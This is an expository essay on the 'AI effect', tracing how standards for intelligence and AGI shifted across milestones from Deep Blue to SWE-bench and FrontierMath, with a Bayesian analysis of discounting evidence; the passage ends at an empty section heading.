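# The AI Effect and the Shifting Definitions of AGI and Dangerous Capability

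## What the AI effect is

One early goal of artificial intelligence (AI) research was a program that could do symbolic mathematics, such as factoring polynomials, differentiating functions, and finding integrals. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a note on the history of a saying about AI, recounts that after researchers made great progress, symbolic mathematics ceased to belong to AI and became a subfield of algorithm design and analysis. Computer scientists had reclassified the programs, which could still do everything they had done before.

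The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Some definitions also imply that this is a mistake. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025), for example, defines it as the denial of AI's intelligence even when a system behaves intelligently. The first definition leaves open whether people are right to stop counting the ability, which may differ from case to case.

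### Where the saying comes from

Pamela McCorduck gave the classic description in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field. Every time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Krašovec notes the timing of this criticism. A judge usually sets a criterion before assessing a candidate, but McCorduck's critics decided that a task had never required thought only after a computer had done it.

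The best-known short version appeared the same year in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", now known as Tesler's theorem. In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler dated the remark to about 1970 and said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

The two versions make different claims. Hofstadter's is about a field of research, and it can have an innocent explanation, since researchers naturally work on what remains unsolved. In 1971 Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with a similar view, that AI is a collective name for problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. This is the earliest entry in O'Toole's dated list of such sayings. Tesler's own wording is about intelligence itself, and he explained it by a motive. He wrote that many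 people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

By the early 1980s the complaint had become a stock joke. O'Toole found three anonymous versions: "If it's useful, it isn't AI" from May 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" from that September, and "If it works, it isn't AI" from 1984. Roger Schank and Larry Hunter wrote in 1985 that an AI idea stops, in some sense, being AI when somebody turns it into a useful system, and two months later Severo Ornstein wrote that thoroughly solved problems become "just another computer program". These versions give different reasons for no longer calling something AI. A useful program that nobody understands would not count as AI under the May 1982 saying, but could under the September one. The quotations show that the complaint was familiar,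 but not how common the habit was among the people it was aimed at.

The line writers now quote most often, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is from October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer credited McCarthy with the line after McCarthy's death. Well-known books by Nick Bostrom (2014), Melanie Mitchell (2019) and Mustafa Suleyman (2023) repeat the attribution, but all rely on a single 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. McCarthy may well have said something similar, but the idea was circulating, attributed to others or to no one, about thirty years before anyone is known to have credited him with it.

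### A lost label, a denied achievement, a replaced test

Writers use "AI effect" for several things that need not occur together. The mildest is that a technology stops being called AI, as happened with symbolic mathematics. Bender (2026), a linguist critical of the field, gives more examples in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*. During the "AI winters", when funders lost interest in AI, work on speech, text, images and planning continued, often without the name. Her explanation doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind about intelligence. She argues that "AI" was a marketing term from the start, which McCarthy and his co-authors needed to hold together diverse projects and appeal to a funding agency, and that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

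People have dropped the label "AI" for funding reasons, but they have also picked it up again. Artzi writes in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* that the name spread to machine learning (the design of programs that extract patterns from data) from outside, through funding initiatives and public communication, and that researchers in the field did not willingly adopt it. Bender lists translation software, automatic transcription and recommendation systems, all of which work, among the things now called AI. The old joke is therefore a poor description of how the label is used today, and O'Toole concedes that the attitude behind it may be obsolete.

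Denying that an achievement took any intelligence is different from changing what it is called, and people keep doing it even as names go in and out of fashion. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* calls computers unbeatable at checkers and chess, then suggests that people marvel at how much the machines accomplish "without any genuine intelligence". Krašovec finds the same denial in writing about the board game go. Until the program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, observers thought the game required something like creative intuition. By 2023 the critic James Bridle was grouping it with chess as a "narrow domain of puzzles", in contrast to imagination and creativity.

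This shift in general tone does not necessarily mean that any individual changed standards, because in Krašovec's account the people who praised go before 2016 and the people who belittled it afterwards are mostly different. Critics can deny an achievement without changing their standard. Meredith Broussard, whom Krašovec also quotes, holds that AlphaGo is not intelligent because it has no consciousness, and anybody who required consciousness all along could have said so before the match. A writer in The American Scholar openly says that critics, the writer included, go on insisting that computers do not think, even as computers keep performing feats that seem to show thinking.

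The record of what machines have done doesn't settle the matter for the other side either. *Will AI Succeed?* quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1995 that computers had already been thinking for 35 years. He and the critics were looking at much the same machines. McCorduck later concluded that the central issue was the social, not scientific, definition of "thinking", and she believed that the quarrel had faded as a generation of intellectuals grew too old to pursue it with conviction. But it has not faded entirely. In June 2026 a contributor to the mailing-list thread *History of AI and Internet* repeated the objection McCorduck had described in 1979, writing of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots: "They do NOT think. Rather they COMPUTE."

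The term "AI effect" also covers replacing one test with a harder one. Bolter (1984) described computers that played checkers and backgammon about as well as any human and could defeat any amateur at chess. He reported that AI programmers nevertheless found chess and logical puzzles "still too mechanical and specialized" and wanted to set their machines something more demanding. This was thirteen years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. The programmers who lost interest in the test were building the programs themselves and had no wish to belittle them. Replacing a test amounts to denying the earlier achievement only when someone also claims that passing the old test showed nothing, and they may have good or bad reasons for that claim.

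### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite error. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding, feeling or intention into a program that has none. It is named after ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Bender explains that ELIZA applied simple rules to whatever the user typed. Some rules swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase, so "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Others responded to a keyword, so a sentence containing "everybody" could produce a ready-made question about who in particular the user had in mind. In its best-known version, ELIZA played a Rogerian psychotherapist, a role in which a speaker can keep a conversation going with almost no knowledge of the world. Users still became attached to it, and this troubled Weizenbaum enough that he wrote a book against the tendency.

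Krašovec traces both effects to people experiencing their own intelligence as self-awareness, which makes it hard for them to conceive of either without the other. They can play along with a weak program, as an audience does at a puppet show, because they know it isn't aware. With a capable program, this becomes difficult. Calling it intelligent would seem to commit them to calling it aware, which they are sure it isn't, so they deny that it is intelligent too. Tesler's explanation, by contrast, is based on human pride. Krašovec draws on existing theories of awareness and a reading of critics' texts, but did not test his explanation with an experiment of his own.

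Krašovec holds that the AI effect was relatively rare while AI performed weakly and became prevalent as performance rose. But most of the sayings on O'Toole's list come from 1979 to 1985, when programs were weak by later standards. The two errors seem to have coexisted in those years, quite possibly in different people: users who confided in a chatbot, and critics who read about a checkers program.

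### Vague standards and receding standards

These disputes rest on a substitution that Alan Turing made openly in 1950. He replaced the question "Can machines think?", which would have required definitions of "machine" and "think", with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden participants and tries to tell which is which. The new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when one participant is a computer as when both are people. Turing used conversation as a *proxy*, a concrete test or achievement taken as a sign that a *target predicate* applies. The target predicate is the word whose application is at issue, in this case "think". Bender grants that in 1950 convincing, open-ended conversation would have seemed a very good proxy for thought. ELIZA gave the first strong hint that a program could simulate conversation by much simpler means, at least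 in a well-chosen setting.

Symbolic mathematics was another proxy for intelligence. The quotation site Quotewise credits Hofstadter with the observation that people have been naive about which qualities, if mechanized, would undeniably constitute intelligence. If the ability to integrate functions is enough, he says, then AI already exists, since programs outdo the best people at it in most cases. Few people would accept that conclusion, so most must reject integration as a proxy. In another remark on Quotewise, Hofstadter says each step towards AI seems merely to reveal "what real intelligence is not". On this reading, people learn something about intelligence when they discard a proxy, whereas on Tesler's they are making an excuse.

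Part of the difficulty is that "intelligent" is a *vague predicate*, a word with borderline cases and no sharp point at which it begins to apply. But vagueness alone does not produce the AI effect. Suppose a father tells his daughter that she may have a full-size bicycle when she is tall. She is not tall at 110 centimetres, and she is tall at 170. Reasonable people would disagree about the heights in between, where no single centimetre makes the difference. She and her father may argue for a year, but she will eventually get the bicycle because the disputed range stays fixed while she grows past it.

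Suppose instead that the father draws a pencil line on the door frame ten centimetres above her head. On each birthday he rubs it out and draws a new one, again ten centimetres above her head, so she never reaches it however much she grows. This standard is precise, since anyone can check it with a ruler, but it moves. A *receding definition* is one whose standard rises in this way as systems approach it.

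A precise standard therefore removes vagueness but doesn't prevent recession. Vagueness can also make recession harder to prove. If the father said only "tall", he can say when his daughter reaches 145 centimetres that he always meant taller, and she can't prove him wrong. If he drew a line and she photographed it, she can show that he moved it and ask why. He might have a reason, such as the shop telling him that the frame is too large for a rider under 150 centimetres.

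Taken literally, Tesler's wording defines intelligence as whatever people can do that machines cannot. Under this definition, no machine could ever have any intelligence, and if machines could do everything, people would have none either. Those who reason this way presumably do not intend that last consequence.

A receding standard for "intelligent" would, by itself, do little harm beyond confusion. But people argue in the same way about "dangerous" and about "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though exact definitions compete). They choose proxies for these words too, and some of the proxies are thresholds, meaning levels of ability that somebody has named in advance as a reason to act. Alarm here means a public judgement, by people able to act, that crossing a threshold calls for a change of course. Anyone who discounts each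 level once a system reaches it, as computer scientists discounted symbolic integration, will always place the alarming level one step higher. This raises the question of whether AI systems could cross every concrete threshold without alarm if the standard keeps rising.

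## From chess to coding: what was said before and after each milestone

The old jokes about AI critics changing their minds are aimed at critics in general, and rarely at a named person who held one standard before an achievement and a different one afterwards. Finding such people takes dated statements from before and after the achievement. There are enough of these to compare for six milestones, from chess in the 1990s to research mathematics in 2026.

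### Chess

In 1958 three founders of AI, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted a year earlier that a computer would be world champion within a decade. He expected the machine to win by concentrating on the few moves that deserved attention, and he helped design a program meant to imitate a grandmaster's thinking.

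Douglas Hofstadter tied chess to general intelligence even more closely in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered that programs that only played chess never would. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and a person's temperament, so it might turn down a game out of boredom and suggest talking about poetry.

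IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess. Korf (1997) explains in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that its main method was alpha-beta minimax search. The program generates its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a certain depth. A formula then scores the position at the end of each line. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) describes a simple formula of this kind, which counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and adjusts for things like king safety. Minimax works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player will pick the move best for them, and the alpha-beta part skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions a second. In February 1996 it won the opening game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match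 4–2. It won the rematch in May 1997.

Hofstadter changed his mind after the first match, more than a year before Kasparov lost a match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in a New York Times article that The Spokesman-Review also ran, as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping wings. His book had treated chess as a creative pursuit like composing music or writing literature. He now ranked chess below music, poetry and literature because it lacked their emotional depth, and he said it would be terrible if a computer created them at an artistic level.

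He had a reason for changing his view. His forecast had linked unbeatable chess to general intelligence, and Deep Blue came close to the first with no trace of the second. That is evidence about what chess requires, but it is weaker support for the next part of his position. He didn't explain why music or poetry would turn out differently, and "an artistic level" is much harder to check than a win at chess.

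Other people in the same article did not need to change their views. Simon admitted that he had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute, but he still said "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because the program could recognize useless possibilities and discard them. The philosopher John Searle, who had argued for years against the possibility of mechanical thought, called chess mathematically trivial and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He held that human intelligence requires consciousness. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested go, or filling in a tax form without getting audited.

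Ernest Davis, a computer scientist reviewing Hofstadter's forecast after the 1996 match, considered it "thoroughly disproved". Deep Blue could not answer an elementary question such as "What is checkmate?" Yet Davis thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, the ability to step outside a game and reason about it, which he believed had helped Kasparov discover the machine's weaknesses. Davis wrote this before a program had beaten the human champion in a match, and he added that the point would stand even if one later did.

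After the 1996 match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted his mistake and disagreed with those who rushed to deny that Deep Blue was intelligent. Many of them argued that the machine only searched "blindly". He replied that any real explanation of intelligence must build it from small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a person's neurons would look just as blind. He considered Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent and faulted it for its narrowness. He wrote that denying that it thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings, a comparison Hofstadter had used to reach the opposite conclusion.

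In *AI as Sport*, a review for *Science*, John McCarthy (1997) criticized computer chess research, comparing it to genetics devoted to breeding racing fruit flies. Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, which he took as a measure of how poorly researchers understood intelligence. Early programs had copied some human habits, such as considering only promising moves, and one Soviet program rejected moves that resembled known bad ones. Programmers dropped both methods because raw search won more games. Programs also never analyzed parts of a position separately, as people do with the king's side and the queen's side. McCarthy argued that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as before but programs would do badly. He wanted future tournaments to admit only programs with severe limits on computation.

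In its list of frequently asked questions, IBM said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf thought IBM was equating AI with the simulation of human thought. He also suspected a marketing motive, because AI's reputation had suffered from unkept promises, including one that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

Hofstadter's view of the match had changed again by the time of *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview with Kim from after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He counted Kasparov's defeat among the first of the "unreachable goals" to topple, followed by go, translation and even the writing of poetry. He had once expected anything remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years. Now he felt obliged to grant that the words of the newest chatbots had meaning, which for him implied ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness, and he found this terrifying. Although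 he had given one of the plainest statements of the AI effect in 1996, he now attributed thought to machines, without returning to the view that chess requires it.

### Go

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the science writer George Johnson proposed in The New York Times that go be the next test. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn, and a go player has about 200. After four moves, there are roughly 1.5 million possible positions in chess and 1.6 billion in go. A computer as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to choose one go move by the same method. Even then, it would have had no good way to score the results, because no single piece decides the game and one stone can reverse the value of a whole region.

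David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest go programs of the time, said that a program would have to "play smart like a person". The astrophysicist Piet Hut thought a computer victory might be a hundred years away. Johnson argued that playing decent go required the intuitive knowledge he called the hallmark of human intelligence, so the defeat of a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

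Nineteen years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's neural networks on millions of moves from human games, then refined them by having the program play against itself. The networks guided a search that concentrated on promising lines of play and sampled among them.

Johnson quoted his own prediction the following month, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted, and wrote, "That doesn't seem so true anymore." Hut told him, "I was way off, clearly". Hut had misjudged a date, whereas Johnson withdrew his claim about what a victory would mean after it happened.

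His reasons came partly from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She said AlphaGo recognized patterns only on a go board and could not cope even with a similar game under different rules. It also needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. Both points were true, and both are serious limits on a claim to general intelligence. But in 1997 Johnson had asked for the recognition of subtle patterns, not for breadth or learning from few examples, and AlphaGo had that ability in some form. He learned from the match that a machine can have it without the other two, which he had apparently not considered possible.

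Other experts disputed a larger claim than Johnson's, made in a post on the technology site Slashdot, that "true AI" needed no more big breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*. He said that most human and animal learning is unsupervised, meaning that nobody labels the examples or scores the answers, and pointed out that he had said so before. Google, whose program had won, was also cautious, writing in its own post about the match that it was "still a long way" from a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. So after AlphaGo the next demands were for transfer to new tasks, learning from little data and learning without supervision, none of which had a contest like the Go match to test it.

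### Pronoun puzzles

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 to try to improve on Turing's conversation game, years before anyone had a good claim to have won that game. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, published a year later by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gave the fullest early account. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain a pronoun whose reference changes between them. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. People see the answer at once. Levesque and his colleagues tried to choose sentences for which word statistics would be of little help, so that a program would need to know something about trophies and suitcases.

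*The Winograd Schema Challenge* considers two claims about what a success would prove. The stronger is that anything able to answer a series of its questions is very probably thinking as people do. The weaker, which the paper prefers, is that the program is very probably behaving in a way that people would take as a sign of thought in a person. Even the weaker claim makes the puzzles a proxy for thinking, and they were hard for programs at the time. The best entry in a 2016 contest scored 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The organizers awarded no prize and did not hold the second round, according to their web page, which has the same title as the paper.

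*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original 285 examples to 2018, with a score of 57.1%. In 2019, researchers took RoBERTa, a language model trained on large amounts of text, trained it further on similar puzzles, and reached 90.1%, about as accurate as people.

Three years later Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of the paper's five authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped write the 2012 paper. The new paper says only that the puzzles "seem to require the use of commonsense knowledge", whereas in 2012 a correct series of answers was supposed to be strong evidence of something like thought. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* states more bluntly that a program can exploit weaknesses in the test without having the human-level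 intelligence the test was meant to detect.

There is some justification for the change. The 2012 proposal was based on the assumption that statistics over large bodies of text would not solve the puzzles, and systems built on such statistics solved them. This could mean that the puzzles never needed common sense, or that text statistics on a large enough scale amount to some of it. The scores are compatible with both readings, and most writers on the subject have chosen the first. Researchers have suggested requiring a program to pick the correct explanation for its answer, or to write one. Adding explanations to pick from makes the questions even harder to compose, and having the program write one brings back the human judge whom the puzzles were supposed to make unnecessary.

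### Conversation

When Turing proposed his game in 1950, he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He therefore expected the reverse of the AI effect, with people using the word "think" more loosely as machines improved.

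Turing treated success in the imitation game as enough but failure as inconclusive. A machine might lose because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does. He said nobody need worry about this objection if the machine played well.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists in San Diego, have run the most careful series of Turing tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports a public online test in which the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for actual people. ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966, scored 22%, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 20%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) explains why they included ELIZA. A program may do well because it imitates people expertly or because the judges are gullible, and if judges reliably catch ELIZA, gullibility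 is a poor explanation for the other program's success.

These games had one judge and one hidden partner. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge held two five-minute conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a program, and then had to say which partner was human. This is closer to Turing's design, and it is harder for the program because the judge can compare it with a real person. The researchers registered their plans in advance and ran the test on two separate groups of participants. If judges guessed at random, a program's expected score would be 50%.

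Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from how often they chose the people it was up against. The two baselines, ELIZA and GPT-4o, scored 23% and 21%.

GPT-4.5 far exceeded Turing's forecast. ELIZA, a program that rearranges the user's own sentences, came close to it. Its score of 23% means that judges identified it correctly 77% of the time, only seven points above the 70% in the forecast. ELIZA also did slightly better than GPT-4o, a far more capable system, so the game evidently does not rank programs by ability. Results depend a good deal on the role the program plays. In the 2024 study, the persona was a young person who wrote very little, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take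 the game seriously. Turing seems to have expected something like this, since the respondent in his sample dialogue pauses for half a minute over an addition and then gets it wrong.

In 2023, Jones and Bergen conceded that the Turing test had "known limitations as a test of intelligence". Judges in their study that year relied mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits, which suggested to them that intelligence in the narrow sense was not enough to pass. Jones and Bergen recommended keeping the test as a measure of natural communication and of deception. In 2025 they claimed the first evidence that an artificial system had passed a standard three-party version. They presented the result as relevant to the debate over what kind of intelligence language models have, but did not say that it ended the debate. The contributor who insisted in June 2026 that such models compute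 rather than think was writing after Turing's condition had been met in full. Turing had expected that use of the word "think" to die out by 2000.

### Coding

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench* (2023) to test whether language models could do a programmer's work on real software. They collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in twelve open-source projects, along with the fixes programmers eventually made. A model receives the code and the problem report and has to write a change to the code. The researchers then run the project's tests, including ones that failed before the real fix and passed after it. The best model at launch solved about 2% of the problems. *SWE-bench* claimed at most that progress on the benchmark would be a step towards more practical, intelligent and autonomous models, and nobody offered the benchmark as a test of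 whether machines think.

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human developers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Companies came to quote their scores on it for each new model. On 23 February 2026, with top scores around 80%, OpenAI stopped supporting the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

OpenAI gave two reasons. First, leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes scores too high. The second reason came from an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low. That is about 82 problems, or one in six in the full set. For example, a test might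 check for a function name that the problem report never mentions, so a good programmer would fail it while a model that remembered the original fix would pass.

By then a rise of a few points could mean better programming or better recall, and nobody outside the companies could easily tell which. OpenAI recommended a newer and harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reached a similar conclusion about the older benchmark in September 2026, rating it "Flawed". OpenAI had helped to build the older test and had its own models competing on it, and other people can check the kind of faults it reported. These facts distinguish the case from the familiar pattern in which a test loses its standing just as machines approach the top.

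### Research mathematics

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. Fields medalist Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest and expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them.

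Like SWE-bench, the collection contained mistakes. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank to 43 problems. If anything, the correction made a high score easier to reach, because correct solutions were no longer marked wrong due to errors in the answer key. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. It then solved the one problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) recounts in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The climb from 5% took fourteen months, although the first and last figures come from slightly different sets of problems.

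The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the paper on the defeat of the Winograd challenge, disputed that Astra was AGI. In the same month LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. A person can agree with both men and still accept the mathematics score in full, since Epoch had offered Tier 4 only as a measure of mathematical ability. LeCun's position closely resembles the one he took after AlphaGo, ten years earlier.

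Attention has already moved to problems without known answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. In mathematics, the next standard is new work that other mathematicians accept, which is closer to what people meant by research all along and will take much longer to assess.

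### Who changed the standard

| Milestone | Claim beforehand | What the system did | What people said afterwards | Next test or demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Hofstadter (1979): only a generally intelligent program could beat anyone | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Hofstadter (1996, after the first match): chess doesn't require thought. Simon: Deep Blue thinks | Music and literature; go; chess with little computing power |
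| Go | Johnson (1997): a win would be a sign of AI nearing "the real thing" | AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 | Johnson (2016): no longer seems so true | Transfer to new tasks; learning from few examples |
| Pronoun puzzles | Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012): success would very probably be behavior that shows thinking in people | Over 90% correct by 2019 | Davis, Morgenstern and others (2022): the puzzles only "seem to require" common sense | Answers with explanations |
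| Conversation | Turing (1950): playing the game well is enough | GPT-4.5 passed as the human 73% of the time in 2025 | Jones and Bergen: relevant to the debate on intelligence. Critics: it computes | A measure of communication and deception |
| Coding | Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023): a step towards more capable models | From 2% to around 80%, on different versions | OpenAI (2026): no longer measures coding ability | SWE-bench Pro |
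| Research mathematics | Tao (2024): hard problems would hold out for years | From 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4, 2025 to 2026 | Marcus (2026): the model isn't AGI | New results |

In three of the six cases, the same people changed their minds about what success showed: Hofstadter on chess, Johnson on go and, to a lesser extent, Davis and Morgenstern on pronoun puzzles. For conversation, different people held different standards. Turing proposed the game, and others, most of them born after he wrote, did not accept the result. The people who built the tests for coding and research mathematics had never claimed that passing them was sufficient for intelligence.

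The count is rough, because one milestone can fit more than one description. In chess alone, Hofstadter changed his standard, Simon and Searle kept theirs and disagreed with each other, and McCarthy had wanted to use chess as a research tool. McDermott and Hut had made an ordinary mistake about timing and changed only their forecasts. The six cases show that people sometimes withdraw a standard after a machine meets it or nearly meets it, and everyone who did so here could point to something they had learned from the machine. The cases don't show how often this happens, because they are all famous, and writers remember milestones partly for the arguments they caused.

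## Correcting a bad test and moving the goalposts

Hofstadter and Johnson each withdrew a standard once a machine had met it or come close, and each gave a reason. Whether the withdrawal was justified depends on that reason. *Proxy revision* means dropping a proxy because one has learned that it did not track the target predicate. *Moving the goalposts* means dropping a proxy only because a system met it. A teacher who strikes out an exam question after noticing that the answer is printed on the back of the sheet is revising a proxy. If she strikes it out because a pupil she considers stupid got it right, she is moving the goalposts.

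Correcting a bad test can look the same from outside as moving the goalposts. People often discover a test's fault only when something passes it, so in both cases the complaint comes after the pass. The timing of the complaint is therefore weak evidence of which one is happening, and it helps more to ask four questions about the complaint.

### Four questions about a dropped test

Whether rejecting a test's result moves the goalposts depends on what the test's supporters said a pass would prove. They may have offered the test as sufficient, so that anything that passes has the quality in question, or only as necessary, so that anything that fails lacks it. Good eyesight is necessary for driving, but someone who passes the eye test can be refused a license on other grounds without any fault in the eye test. Turing offered conversation as sufficient, so a person who agreed with him and now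 rejects GPT-4.5's result should explain why. The researchers who built SWE-bench owe no such explanation because they never said that fixing software proves general intelligence, and neither does a critic who rejected a test from the start.

One way to tell a correction from a moved goalpost is to check whether the reason for dropping the test is independent of the pass. A reason is independent if it would have counted against the test even when no machine could pass it. SWE-bench's faulty grading is an independent reason, because it rejects correct solutions whoever writes them. "A computer did it, so it can't take intelligence" is not, because it assumes what the test was supposed to determine. Deep Blue is a less obvious case, since people learned from the machine itself how far search could go in chess. That reason for dropping chess is still independent of the pass, because a proof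 in 1979 that fast search would beat every human player would have discredited chess as a proxy for intelligence just as thoroughly.

A new standard that most people would fail cannot be necessary for thought, because ordinary people are the clearest examples of thinking beings. Hofstadter's move from chess to music "at an artistic level" has this problem, since few people compose at that level and nobody concludes that the rest don't think. The objection doesn't apply to tests for a rare quality, such as using new theorems as a standard for research mathematicians.

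Finally, does the critic say what would now count as intelligence? If the critic names a new test in terms that others can check, they can later tell whether the critic has changed it, which they can't do if the critic only rejects the old test. Rejecting a test without offering another isn't always bad faith, because people can recognize that a test is poor without being able to design a better one. But a critic who has no idea what would show that a system is intelligent has little basis for being confident that it isn't.

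### Why small discounts add up

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a belief to new evidence, shows how much a milestone should count. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a new system is general, meaning that it can cope with most of what people can, and a 0.9 chance that it is narrow. She expects a general system to pass a certain test with probability 0.9 and a narrow one with probability 0.05. The system passes. Her new belief is the chance that the system is general and passes, divided by the total chance of a pass:

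(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

Then a programmer shows that plain search is enough to pass the test. Ana now expects a narrow system to pass with probability 0.9, the same as a general one. The calculation becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81), and her belief returns to 0.1. The pass is no longer evidence that the system is general, but Ana has done nothing wrong. She would have been moving the goalposts if she had raised the 0.05 to 0.9 without learning anything about how a narrow system could pass.

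Next, suppose one system passes ten different tests, none very demanding. A general system would pass each with probability 0.9 and a narrow one with probability 0.5. A single pass raises Ana's belief from 0.1 to only about 0.17, so she can reasonably give it little weight. But each pass multiplies the odds that the system is general by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the passes are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by about 357. The odds go from 9 to 1 against to almost 40 to 1 in favor, a probability of about 0.975.

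Ben, a critic, also treats each pass as weak evidence, but he resets his estimate to 0.1 before considering the next. He judges each test correctly, but the resets make him wrong about the total. To justify staying at 0.1 after ten passes, he would have to show that each test is worthless, with narrow systems passing it as often as general ones do, and not just that it is weaker than people once thought.

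The calculation also depends on one system passing all ten tests. Deep Blue could pass one. On the same figures, a system with one pass and nine failures would have about a one in ten million chance of being general. For decades, separate machines built for separate purposes reached the milestones, and critics could discount them all without making Ben's mistake. That argument is much weaker against a language model that converses, writes software and proves theorems. Critics can still point to such a model's failures, which are real evidence against generality, and in the example one failure cancels nearly three passes.

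Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. It requires that a narrow system's result on one test not affect its chance of passing the next, which shared training data can make false. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a narrow system's training covered material resembling all ten tests, and that with this training it would pass each test as often as a general system. Suppose also that its overall chance of passing any single test is still 0.5. Ten passes now bring Ana's belief to about 0.52 instead of 0.975, because they nearly rule out a narrow system that got lucky ten times but hardly count against one trained on similar material.

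A modest suspicion that a system saw the test questions during training can undo most of the evidence from a long list of benchmarks. Researchers can restore much of that evidence by testing the system on material it could not have seen in training.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

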